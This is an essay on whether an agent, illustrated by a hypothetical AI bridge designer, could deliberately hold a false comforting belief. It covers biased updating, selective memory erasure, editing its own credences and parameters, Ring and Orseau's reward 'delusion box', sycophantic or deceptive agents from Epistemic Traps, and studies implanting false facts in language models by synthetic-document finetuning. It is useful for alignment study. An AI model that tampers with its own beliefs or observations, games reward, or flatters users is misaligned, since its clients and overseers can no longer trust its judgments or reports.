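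Beddor uses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka to explain what is wrong with resolving in advance to disregard evidence, which Harman's reply does not explain. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Many philosophers conclude that you can't rationally intend to drink the toxin, because you know that drinking it will be irrational when the time comes. Beddor says the same about a plan to disregard evidence. He thinks that avoiding evidence is sometimes rational, but that disregarding evidence one already has never is.

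An irrational agent might disregard it anyway, so how much bias would the designer need? Suppose the bridge has fallen, and the designer starts with a credence of 0.5 that it fell and sees ten blurred photographs, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. Typically, eight will show a collapse and two will show a standing bridge. The designer counts each photograph of a collapse once but can count those of a standing bridge several times.

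| Times it counts each favourable photograph | Credence that the bridge is standing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

Counting good news twice noticeably raised the designer's confidence when it had one photograph, but makes almost no practical difference when it has ten. Since unfavourable photographs are four times as common, the designer has to count each favourable one more than four times to become confident in the bridge. If the photographs were right 99% of the time, it would have to count each favourable one more than 99 times. Mild bias can therefore preserve a false belief when evidence is scarce or ambiguous, but plentiful evidence will overcome it. A bias strong enough to preserve the belief anyway may be hard for the designer to overlook in its own reasoning.

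### Forgetting

Beddor's argument doesn't rule out plans that work by influencing your future self. Perhaps you can't rationally intend to drink the toxin, but you could do something today that would make you drink it later, such as visiting a hypnotist. The designer could likewise change the information available to its future self, for example by erasing the photographs from its memory.

Forgetting can restore an old belief but can't create a new one. If the designer had a credence of 0.99 before it saw the photographs, erasing its memory of them could restore that credence, but if it was undecided, erasing the memory will only make it undecided again.

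The designer must also forget that it erases evidence selectively. Suppose it knows that it keeps clear photographs of a standing bridge and erases clear photographs of a collapsed one. It finds no photographs in its memory, and thinks there was an even chance that it looked. If it began with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge was standing, three equally likely possibilities remain: the bridge is standing and it did not look, the bridge fell and it did not look, or the bridge fell and it erased the photographs. Its credence that the bridge is standing should now be one third. If it were sure that it had looked, it could conclude from the missing photographs that the bridge had fallen.

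Some philosophers have thought that any successful plan of this kind must involve forgetting. Jon Elster held that nobody can believe something while believing that the belief stems from a decision to believe it. David Pears similarly wrote that the planner must at some point lose sight of the motive. Cook (1987) argues against them with a counterexample in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*.

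Nick is a student at a small fundamentalist college who wants to be a biologist. He believes that evolutionary theory is false and that scripture settles disputed questions, but he can see that these views will ruin his career, and he does not want to live as a hypocrite. He decides to make himself believe in evolution by going to Harvard, where he expects that teachers he admires, social pressure and the strain of constantly using a theory he rejects will change his mind. Six years later, he believes in evolution. He remembers his plan and finds it funny that he once needed one to believe something so obvious.

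Nick's standards of evidence have changed along with his belief. The older Nick dismisses the younger Nick's views as a product of social pressure, just as the younger Nick would dismiss the older Nick's, so remembering the plan does not undermine the belief.

Cook's example shows that an agent can remember choosing a belief and still hold it. But the example is less useful to the designer, because Nick's new belief is true and almost everything he meets at Harvard supports it. Cook says an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could become a creationist in the same way. But that biologist would have to keep the new standards while still encountering evidence that would have counted heavily under the old ones. Cook also observes that people can apply different standards to different subjects, provided they don't notice or have some vague excuse. The designer could do the same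 by judging every bridge strictly except its first.

### Leaving the truth out of the possibilities

With all these methods, the designer can still consider the possibility that its bridge fell. If it could not, no amount of evidence would convince it that the bridge had fallen. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

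*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents with this limitation. In one of its models, an agent seeks a user's approval by either agreeing or giving an honest correction. It assumes that the approval rates for agreement and honesty add up to 100%, so it can't represent a world in which users usually approve of both. Suppose users in fact approve of agreement 60% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that honesty would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing and has no reason to try honesty. An agent that starts out honest sees 80% approval, so it stays honest and has no reason to try agreeing.

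Another of their models concerns risk. The agent does not know how often a risky action fails, but it assumes that the rate lies between a lower and an upper limit. If *p* is the true rate, then after enough experience of the risky action the agent settles on

$$\theta^{*} = \max\left(\theta_{\text{low}},\ \min(\theta_{\text{high}},\ p)\right)$$

The agent settles on the true rate if its limits allow it, and otherwise on the nearest rate they do allow. Xu and colleagues apply the model to an agent that can deceive people at the risk of getting caught, but the model also fits the bridge designer. Suppose a heavy joint is worth 0.6, and a cheap one is worth 1 if it holds and nothing if it fails. The designer should then use the heavy joint if the cheap one fails more than 40% of the time. But if the true rate is 50% and the designer can't conceive of a rate above 5%, it will settle on 5% and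 keep using cheap joints however many fail.

This method's output is very stable, since more data only bring the agent closer to the limit. Its weakness is that the misfit never goes away. The designer expects about 50 out of 1,000 cheap joints to fail, and about 500 do. If the designer can check its forecasts from outside the model, it could discover that something is wrong, even if it can't tell what.

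The agents in *Epistemic Traps* want approval or a good payoff, not to be mistaken, and the researchers set the limits on what the agents can believe. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the patterns their theory predicts. Such a match would be evidence about how mistakes persist, but would not show that any of the models valued being mistaken. An agent that wanted to exclude a hypothesis for itself would again have to think of the hypothesis to know what to exclude. It could then exclude the hypothesis only by altering its own mind in some more drastic way.

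### Editing memory or parameters

A machine with access to its own workings might come close to believing at will by finding the stored number that represents its credence in a claim and changing it from 0.01 to 0.99.

An agent can tamper with its inputs without coming to believe anything false. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argue that an agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability of two thirds is enough. Agents that want to reach a goal defined by their observations, or to predict their own inputs, would use the box too. An agent that wants knowledge would not use it consistently, because it would miss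 what it could learn from the world outside. Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information from the world, and it may know that it wrote the reward signal itself. This agent prefers a certain input, but the bridge designer prefers a certain belief, so a forged photograph of the footbridge would be useless to the designer if it remembered forging it.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that agents could avoid the delusion box if their goals referred to a model of the world that they had learned from experience. He compares this to caring about his dogs. He judges how they are from his mental picture of them, even when they are out of sight. Because he wants the dogs themselves to be well, he avoids delusions that would make the picture inaccurate, which he could predict would leave him unable to look after them. The same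 kind of foresight gives the designer a reason to edit its credence to 0.99, because it wants a credence of 0.99 and predicts that the edit will produce one.

A designer that accurately understands its own mind can edit it to hold any credence it likes. The edit may not last, though. If the designer still updates by Bayes' rule, four more blurred photographs of a collapse will lower its credence from 0.99 to about 0.28. It could set the credence to exactly 1, which no blurred photograph can lower. But it would then assign probability zero to seeing a perfectly reliable photograph of the ruins, and Bayes' rule does not define what it should believe if it saw one.

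The designer may also remember making the edit. It would then know that its credence would be 0.99 whether or not the bridge had fallen, and Williams thought no believer could be in that position. It could change its standards of evidence, as Nick did, or erase the memory. If it erases only that memory, it still has the photographs and any calculations that used them, and could work out that the bridge fell.

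## What a false belief costs in competence

Suppose one of these methods works, and the designer now believes its footbridge is standing. It will use that belief when it designs other bridges. The harm depends on how far the belief is from the truth, how many decisions rely on it, and what else the designer has to get wrong to keep believing it.

### Why a little optimism is cheap

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker work out what it would be best to believe if looking forward to good things is itself enjoyable. They argue that the usual assumption in economics, that accurate beliefs serve an agent best because they lead to the best decisions, holds only if expectations about the future don't affect how the agent feels now. A saver who overestimates her chances of being rich enjoys the prospect more, but she also saves too little, because agents in this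 theory act on the same beliefs that please them. Oster and colleagues apply the theory to people at risk of Huntington disease.

To find the best beliefs, start with any set of beliefs and work out how an agent who held them would behave. At each moment the agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility according to those beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker call this expected utility "felicity", and it covers remembered and present pleasures as well as anticipated ones. Then work out how much felicity the agent would have on average over its life:

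$$W = \mathbf{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{E}_t(U)\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of periods in the agent's life, and *Ê*ₜ(*U*) is the utility the agent expects at time *t*, given its own beliefs. **E** is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. Optimism raises *W* by making the agent expect more utility, but lowers it by leading to worse decisions. The best beliefs maximize *W*.

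The agent has these beliefs from the start and never gets to choose them again. It can still be a perfect Bayesian that updates correctly from an overly hopeful prior. Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process that produces the beliefs as hard-wired and subconscious. Their agent doesn't know that its beliefs may be biased, so it can't correct for the bias, and it never has to plan to deceive itself. What it can believe is limited. For instance, it can exaggerate the chance that its lottery ticket will win, but it can't believe that it will win without a ticket.

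Their main result is that a small optimistic bias usually brings a "first-order" gain in anticipation and only a "second-order" loss from worse decisions. An example simpler than any in their paper shows what this means. Let *p* be the true probability that things will go well and *q* the credence the agent acts on. Comfort is worth *aq*, so it rises steadily with confidence. Mistakes cost *k*(*q* − *p*)², so doubling the error quadruples the cost. The agent's total is then

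$$aq - k(q-p)^2$$

and the credence that makes it largest is

$$q^{*} = p + \frac{a}{2k}$$

The cost has this shape because decisions near the best one are usually almost as good. A bridge with 1% too much steel is only slightly worse than a bridge with the right amount. With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *k* = 10, the best credence is 0.55:

| Credence | Comfort gained | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain |
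|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.400 | −0.200 |

The number *k* measures how much is at stake in acting well. If *k* is 100, perhaps because the agent will use the belief in ten times as many decisions, the best credence falls to 0.505. Brunnermeier and Parker cite psychological experiments that fit this pattern, in which people report the most optimistic probabilities when nothing depends on their answers. By contrast, weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds make very accurate predictions.

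This seems encouraging for an agent that wants to be both comfortable and competent, but the bridge designer wants a much larger bias, with a credence of 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.01. If *a* is 1, the formula recommends this only when *k* is about 0.51, so that mistakes hardly matter. If *k* stays at 10, *a* has to be about 19.6, and the loss from worse decisions is then about 9.6, nearly 400 times the loss in the best row of the table. The designer would still think this worthwhile, since it would value the extra comfort at about 19.2, but its clients would get worse bridges and none of the comfort. If capability is measured without regard to the designer's own goals, a stronger wish for the belief only means a bigger loss.

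When an agent chooses between a few fixed options, by contrast, a distorted credence makes the choice worse only if it changes which option the agent picks. In the earlier example, the designer should use the cheap joint only if its credence that the footbridge is standing is above 0.6. If the evidence supports 0.5, it can raise its credence to 0.59 without changing anything it builds. At 0.61 it switches to the cheap joint and loses 0.1 per bridge on average. Raising its credence further, to 0.99, adds no loss from the choice of joint. If the evidence supports only 0.01, however, switching loses 0.59 per bridge on average.

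Even agents that weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm it does to their decisions can end up far from the truth. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, investors can buy a risky asset or bet against it, and the true chance that the asset does well is 75%. Once prices have settled, 78% of the investors put the chance at 82% and buy. The others put it at 38% and bet against the asset, so they look forward to its failure. Both groups do equally well by the measure *W*. Brunnermeier and Parker also show that investors whose utility has no upper limit will buy an asset that loses money on average if it is enough like a lottery ticket.

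They argue that agents like theirs are harder to exploit than agents with fixed biases, because the bias responds to how much the agent would lose by being wrong. That defence would cover a designer that only moderately wanted to believe in its footbridge, but not one that had to believe in it whatever the consequences, since that bias would be fixed.

### How one falsehood can require others

In the formula, an agent can change a credence without changing anything else. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents also know exactly what each action would lead to in each situation, and are wrong only about how likely the situations are. The designer may lack this advantage, because to go on believing in its footbridge, it may have to misunderstand how something works.

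Suppose an agent is certain that a collapsed bridge is still standing. It sees 100 photographs of the bridge from cameras that are right 80% of the time, and 80 of them show the collapse. The agent may conclude that these cameras are right only 20% of the time. It will then take their pictures of other bridges as evidence for the opposite of what they show. If its credence that a second bridge is standing is 0.5, a picture of that bridge in pieces will raise that credence to 0.8, when it should fall to 0.2.

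The designer could instead decide that a rival forged only the pictures of the footbridge. It could then keep trusting the cameras elsewhere, but it would falsely believe that it had an enemy and might start paying for guards.

The designer could also leave its other beliefs as they are and accept the contradiction. Philosophers often argue against this with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together are guaranteed to lose money. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.99 that the footbridge is standing and, based on the photographs, a credence of 0.6 that it fell. A bookmaker sells the designer one ticket for 0.95 that pays 1 if the bridge is standing, and another for 0.55 that pays 1 if it fell. Each ticket costs less than the designer thinks it is worth, so it buys both. It pays 1.50 in total and gets back 1 whether or not the bridge fell.

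Bostrom accepts that incoherent agents are open to this trick but doubts that it gives them a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that never bets, would lose little. It may also save effort by not making all its beliefs consistent.

He is probably right about many small inconsistencies, but an agent can lose money in this way even if no one tries to exploit it. If the designer bases its maintenance budget on one credence and its demolition budget on the other, it may pay one crew to paint the footbridge and another to clear away the rubble. The loss depends on how often the two credences affect the same plans.

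### Minds that think 2 + 2 = 5

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a possible objection to the usual arguments for the thesis, taking them one at a time. The objection is that these arguments prove too much. If they show that a very intelligent mind could want only paperclips, they might also show that such a mind could think 2 + 2 = 5.

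The objection works against the argument that relies only on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, and it would be as surprising if none of them wanted paperclips as if none believed that 2 + 2 = 5. But as Arbital points out, the minds that made this arithmetic mistake might be weak or have other defects. The same could be true of the minds that wanted paperclips, so the argument supports only a very weak form of the thesis.

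Other arguments for the thesis don't carry over so easily to false beliefs. One draws on David Hume's distinction between facts and values. An agent doesn't have to predict its own preferences to predict how matter will behave, so a programmer could change the preferences without changing the predictions. There is no similar reason to expect that a programmer could change an agent's arithmetic without harming its predictions.

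Another argument is that a paperclip maximiser would do science as well as anyone else, because it could see that science leads to more paperclips. According to the entry, there is no obvious parallel for an agent that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Theorists have designed, at least on paper, agents that will pursue whatever goal they are given, but nobody has a design for an otherwise effective agent that lets its makers choose what it believes 2 + 2 equals.

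False beliefs most resemble goals when an agent considers modifying itself. Just as a paperclip maximiser would refuse to remove its goal, an agent that thinks the sky is green might refuse to make itself think the sky is blue, because the edit would seem to introduce a mistake. But if the agent understands how its sensors work, it will want to look at the sky and update its belief, whereas no sensor reading would give the paperclip maximiser a reason to want fewer paperclips.

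These contrasts are convincing as far as they go, but they compare strange goals with false beliefs, and the bridge designer's strange goal requires it to hold a certain belief. Arbital's strong form of the thesis offers a test for this case. It holds that if we could work out how to achieve something for a large enough fee, an agent that wanted it for its own sake could be at least as good at achieving it. If aliens paid us to make paperclips, we would have no special intellectual difficulty in making them, but we would have a great deal if they paid us to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 and still build good bridges.

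Arbital's entry makes an exception for goals that "require cognitive algorithms and not just results", such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Wanting to hold a particular belief plausibly falls under this exception, since it constrains the agent's own thinking. If so, the designer's handicap would not refute the strong form of the thesis, but the exception would cover more goals than that odd example suggests.

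Some people go further and argue that false beliefs never really help a well-designed agent. A machine chooses actions by using a model of the world to predict their results, so it has nothing to gain from errors in the model. On this view, apparent counterexamples rely on defects of human psychology. An athlete may play better if she is sure of winning, but the benefit comes from not being afraid, and a person with a better-organised mind could be unafraid while knowing the odds. Similarly, people may be safer not knowing how to make a dangerous weapon, but only if they can't trust themselves not to make one.

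Placebos are a harder case for this view, because a patient may feel better only if she believes that the pill contains medicine. A machine might not have this weakness. The argument doesn't rule out that the designer benefits from its false belief, because the designer wants the belief for its own sake. But it does suggest that the designer shouldn't expect the belief to offset any of the damage by improving its bridges.

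### Which false beliefs are expensive

A mistake about history can do almost no harm to an agent's competence. In the formal models that Bostrom describes, information has no value to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions. If the designer believes that its footbridge opened on a Tuesday when it opened on a Wednesday, its other bridges will be just as good. Whether the footbridge fell is also a fact about the past, but it is evidence about the kind of joint the designer used. A mistake about that would do much less harm if the designer stopped using that kind of joint for another reason, such as a change in the price of steel.

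Mistakes in arithmetic do much more damage to competence. Suppose the designer believes that 2 + 2 = 5 and otherwise calculates normally. Since it also knows that 2 + 2 = 4, it can conclude that 4 = 5 and, by subtracting 4 from both sides, that 0 = 1. It can then multiply both sides by the weight of a lorry and conclude that the lorry weighs nothing.

The agent could avoid this by refusing to draw any further conclusions from the false sum. But it would still think that two pairs of cables could hold 5 tonnes together when each pair could hold 2, and it would make similar errors in nearly every bridge. If it always used 4 when a bridge depended on the answer, its bridges would be safe, but we would have reason to doubt that it believed that 2 + 2 = 5.

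A false belief about one's own abilities can also affect many decisions. Suppose that 10% of the designer's plans contain a serious mistake, which costs 100 to fix after construction. For 5, it can have a plan checked, which will catch any mistake in time to fix it for free. Without checks it loses an average of 10 per plan, so checks are worth buying. If it thinks that only 1% of its plans contain a mistake, it expects to lose only 1 per plan and doesn't buy them. This leaves it worse off by an average of 5 per plan. Its overconfidence may also lead it to take on jobs that it can't do, and if it checks less of its work, it will discover fewer of its mistakes.

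Brunnermeier and Parker mention that people might only be able to bias their beliefs through beliefs about their own ability. If comforting beliefs usually work this way, people are relying on one of the more harmful kinds. The designer's belief about its footbridge could become harmful in the same way. The mistake may stay small if the designer thinks the bridge is standing because of lucky weather, but if it thinks the bridge is standing because its designs don't fail, it will make the same mistake about every bridge it builds.

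### Putting false facts into language models

Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave language models false beliefs provide some evidence about how far such errors spread. Because the researchers imposed these beliefs, the experiments bear only on the harm a false belief does, not on whether an agent could value having one.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

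For each claim, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. They compared it with writing the claim into Llama's instructions and with editing the parameters thought to store a particular fact.

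The false beliefs affected much more than answers to direct questions. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Models trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with the false claim, except when the claim was among the most blatant. Editing the parameters rarely had this effect.

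Another false claim was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it built this imaginary effect into the code. It also planned to test the new algorithm on past market data, which might have exposed the mistake. An agent that believes a false claim does worse at tasks that depend on it, but routinely testing its work can limit the damage.

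Beliefs don't have to spread this far. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about the claim much as before but was much less likely to apply it to related problems. A belief this limited would do less harm, but it would also be less like a belief, at least if believing something involves a tendency to act as though it were true.

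Most of the beliefs survived challenge. Telling the model that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles weakened them only slightly. In four-turn debates, another language model pointed out contradictions, and the trained model often argued back. Models given the claim only in their instructions gave it up far more readily.

More reasoning did not help much either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, or pieces of text. It rarely gave up a false claim while reasoning. Across models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. This counts against the idea that a more capable system will automatically find and remove its errors. But Slocum and colleagues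 suggest that current training may give models little reason to question what they firmly believe, and that future training might give them more.

Training implanted the most blatant falsehoods less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Claims that the original model rated as less probable were generally harder to implant. None of the claims was as basic as 2 + 2 = 5, which would presumably be harder still.

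It is also hard to know when a language model believes something. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies that may not amount to a clear belief. The model that used the inverse cube law and also rejected it is an example. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports another mixed case, in which models were trained to adopt whatever facts appear in a marked section of their instructions. This worked better than stating the facts to an ordinary model, but the resulting beliefs gave way under repeated push-back more easily than those from synthetic documents.

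The main tests in *Believe It or Not* all concern the implanted claim, so they can't show whether a model also became worse at, say, algebra. They did reveal that, as a side effect of the basic version of the training, models tended to bring up the subject of the false claim where it didn't belong. For example, one claim was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had strong trial results and unanimous approval, and the drug turned up in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and putting a tag at the top of each synthetic document made this much rarer but did not eliminate it.

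Other experiments have looked at beliefs that should not change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines, for instance, whether a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 will also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. A model with 3 billion parameters consistently adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept its unrelated beliefs steadier but did not always adjust the related ones, so its beliefs sometimes fit together badly.

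Training a model on opinions can also change its behavior on distant topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was weaker on questions further from the training material, but it still affected their behavior on a separate test of gender bias. An engineer who checked only the questions closest to an implanted belief could therefore miss some of its harmful effects.

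## Keeping an accurate model alongside the false belief

The designer might avoid most of this damage by keeping an accurate record of the collapse and using it at work. In the earlier example, a designer that acted on a credence of 0.99 when the evidence supported 0.01 lost an average of 0.59 per bridge. A designer that took comfort from a credence of 0.99 but used 0.01 to choose its joints would lose nothing, and its clients would get the same bridges as before.

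### Which state is the belief

This arrangement faces a dilemma. If the designer uses the accurate record to choose a joint and to decide whether to send people across the footbridge, the number 0.99 looks like part of a pretence, and the designer doesn't have the belief it wants. If it uses 0.99 for these decisions instead, it really does believe that the bridge is standing, but it makes the mistakes that follow from that belief.

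Human self-deception raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who insists that she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters hinting that she will soon be gone. Her preparations suggest that she expects to die. Mele replies that she may believe she is well while also thinking there is a significant chance that she isn't.

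If Mele is right, a single credence can produce behaviour that looks like two beliefs. Suppose the designer has only one credence that the footbridge is standing, 0.99. Sending walkers across in the dark without checking would gain 1 by saving them a detour if the bridge is standing, but lose 1,000 if it has fallen. The expected gain is about 1 and the expected loss is 10, so the designer will check first, without needing a secret record. But in most of its decisions the possible loss is smaller relative to the gain. With the same credence it will go on choosing the cheap joint, so the false belief still harms its other bridges.

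Some philosophers accept that the comforting state is a pretence. Doggett, in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, quotes Gendler's view that in the "cleanest and most interesting cases" self-deceivers pretend that something is so, often while believing that it isn't. Gendler thinks the pretence can largely take over the role that belief normally plays. Porcher (2014), in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, objects with Van Leeuwen's argument that other attitudes can prompt action only against a background of belief. For example, a child pretending that a mud pie is food will lift it to her mouth, but she won't swallow it because she believes it is mud.

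Others object that people who know the truth and pretend otherwise hardly seem deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "escapism" as a better name for this, since they are only avoiding thoughts about something they believe. Escapism may be enough for someone who wants comfort, but the designer wants an actual false belief.

### What counts as believing

Suppose the designer contains three representations of whether the footbridge is standing. Its planning software uses a credence of 0.01 that it is. A separate memory slot holds the number 0.99, and the designer works to keep it there. A third part writes "the footbridge succeeded" whenever a client asks. Philosophers' accounts of belief differ on what this machine believes.

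On one common account, a belief is a representation stored in the mind, but storage alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hypothetical robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula for water. To believe the sentence, the robot must be ready to use it to draw conclusions and work out how to get what it wants. By this test, the designer believes that its bridge fell. It acts to protect the number 0.99 but doesn't rely on that number when it reasons or plans.

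If belief is whatever an agent would sincerely assert, the third part matters more. Philosophers have traditionally taken readiness to assent to a claim as a sign of belief, if the speaker understands the words and wants to reveal a real opinion. Software that prints a fixed sentence meets neither condition. It would come closer to meeting them if it consulted the designer's record of its own beliefs and that record was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Funkhouser and Fernández describe self-deceivers in roughly this way, as people who mistakenly think they believe the comforting claim.

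A designer in this condition would sincerely say that it believed in the footbridge, but its planning software would still use 0.01, so its bridges would be as good as ever. It would wrongly think it had the belief it wants, and so would have no reason to keep trying to acquire it. This would last only as long as the designer misunderstood its own mind, because a designer that could inspect its planning software would find the 0.01.

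On a third account, what an agent believes depends on how it is disposed to behave, whatever its internal parts are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If he behaves just as a human fan would, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what goes on in his head.

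Dispositions can vary from one situation to another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He calls these "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. The designer that praises its footbridge but avoids its joint is another such case, so it has only part of what it wants.

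A belief doesn't have to affect behaviour often, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who never travels and believes that Nice has at least one church. The belief may never affect what he does, but presumably it would if he were in Nice looking for a church. On this account, the designer's 0.99 would be a real belief if the designer would rely on it when the footbridge mattered, but not if the designer would always use the accurate record instead.

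The distinction between belief and acceptance is more promising for the designer. Patrick Bondy, as described on the book-discussion website Syndicate, says that believing something involves feeling that it is true or probably true, or being disposed to feel this, and we can't change such feelings at will. Accepting something means being willing to treat it as true when deliberating, which we can choose to do. People normally accept what they believe, but they can do one without the other. For example, an engineer might design a bridge to withstand a storm that she doesn't believe will ever come.

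The designer could likewise believe that its footbridge is standing and accept, whenever it plans a bridge, that the footbridge fell. On Bondy's account, it would then keep the belief and still design good bridges. But the account identifies belief partly by a feeling that something is true, and it is unclear what would count as such a feeling in a machine. If the memory slot holding 0.99 has no effect except to satisfy the designer's goal, we have little reason to call it one. In people, the feeling usually also affects what they notice and what they forget to check.

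### Separation by subject

A designer that strictly judges every bridge except its first, a footbridge, doesn't keep the truth about that footbridge anywhere. It relies on its other knowledge being good enough to make up for the missing fact.

Whether this works depends on how much other evidence the designer has. Suppose it has built 50 bridges with the cheap joint, and 25 of them fell, including the footbridge. If it counts the footbridge as a success, it will put the failure rate at 48% instead of 50%. The heavy joint is the better choice above 40%, so the designer will still choose it. But if it has built only two such bridges, and only the footbridge fell, the same mistake changes its estimate from 50% to zero, and it will choose the cheap joint.

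How easily the designer can keep an accurate model alongside a false belief also depends on how it stores information. Some philosophers think minds represent the world with something like sentences, and others with something like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if you move a mountain on a map, you automatically change its distance from everything else. If you change one sentence about the mountain, the other sentences stay the same until you work out the consequences. Inconsistent beliefs are therefore easier to explain if minds use sentences. A designer with a sentence-like memory could keep one false statement about its footbridge separate from everything else it knows. With a map-like memory, it might need a second map for the footbridge alone and some way of deciding which map to use.

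The designer would actually hold the false belief and would act on it in matters concerning the footbridge, perhaps by inviting clients to see it. Doing so would somewhat harm the designer's interests and would also expose the belief to evidence, since the clients would find no bridge. The belief is safest when the designer seldom has reason to act on it, as with the church in Nice.

### Separation by time

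The designer could also believe the truth for eight working hours a day and the falsehood it wants to believe for the other sixteen. At nine it would load the photographs into memory, and at five it would erase them and restore its credence of 0.99 in the falsehood. Each state would guide everything the designer did while it lasted, so each would be a belief on any of the accounts above.

People's confidence can rise and fall in a similar way. In a hypothetical case from Chan and Rowbottom, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband is sure that his wife is faithful until he finds evidence that she isn't. His confidence collapses, and he realises how much he wants her to be faithful. He then dwells on signs of her love until he is more confident than his evidence warrants.

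It is hard to decide when to switch. A fixed timetable is simple, but if someone calls at midnight to ask whether walkers can use the footbridge, the designer may wrongly say yes. Switching whenever the truth is important would be better, but in the evening the designer believes the bridge is standing, so the call may not seem important. Something else would have to recognise the emergency, and it could do that reliably only if it knew the bridge had fallen.

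As with any selective erasure, the designer must also forget the routine, unless it erases all its files every night whatever they contain.

### What people recall when accuracy pays

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) used a memory experiment to study how people maintain a flattering view of themselves when they keep getting feedback. The experiment gives some evidence about whether people can keep an unwelcome truth available in memory. Zimmermann (2019) set out the design in a working paper with the same title.

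Participants solved ten visual puzzles, which Zimmermann told them were of a kind often used to measure intelligence. He then placed each participant in a group with nine people who had already taken the test. Participants estimated the chance that they ranked in the top half of their group, and earned more if their estimates were accurate. Next, he told each participant whether three randomly chosen members of their group had ranked higher or lower than they had. Participants had to repeat this feedback on the next screen, so they must have taken it in.

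Zimmermann compared each person with only three others, so the feedback depended partly on luck. Someone who ranked fifth, for example, had about a 40% chance of hearing that at least two of the three had beaten them. Because people with the same rank could get good or bad news, Zimmermann could separate the effect of the news from the effect of ability.

Some participants gave a second estimate on the same day, either at once or after 15 minutes, and others gave it a month later. On the same day, people became more confident after good news and less confident after bad news. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but confidence after bad news had returned to about its earlier level. Zimmermann found little sign that people had given bad news less weight when they first heard it, so it seems to have lost its influence afterwards.

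In another version, he asked people a month later to recall the feedback itself, and paid them for accuracy. They recalled bad news less accurately than good news. They also seemed to suppress memories of the test more broadly.

He then repeated this version with much higher pay for accurate recall, and recall improved. He reasoned that money could not bring back erased memories, so people must have been suppressing memories that they could still retrieve when enough money was at stake. In a further version, he told participants right after the feedback that in a month they would be paid for judging their rank accurately. This made bad news have a larger effect on their later estimates.

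The result with higher pay is better evidence than the warning that people had stored the truth. But they might have answered more accurately because they tried harder to reconstruct the feedback, perhaps by remembering how difficult the puzzles had felt. The warning is weaker evidence about retrieval because it came before anyone had time to forget, so it may just have led people to keep the bad news in mind. People may also rehearse pleasant memories more often because they enjoy them, which would make them remember good news longer even if they weren't trying to protect a belief.

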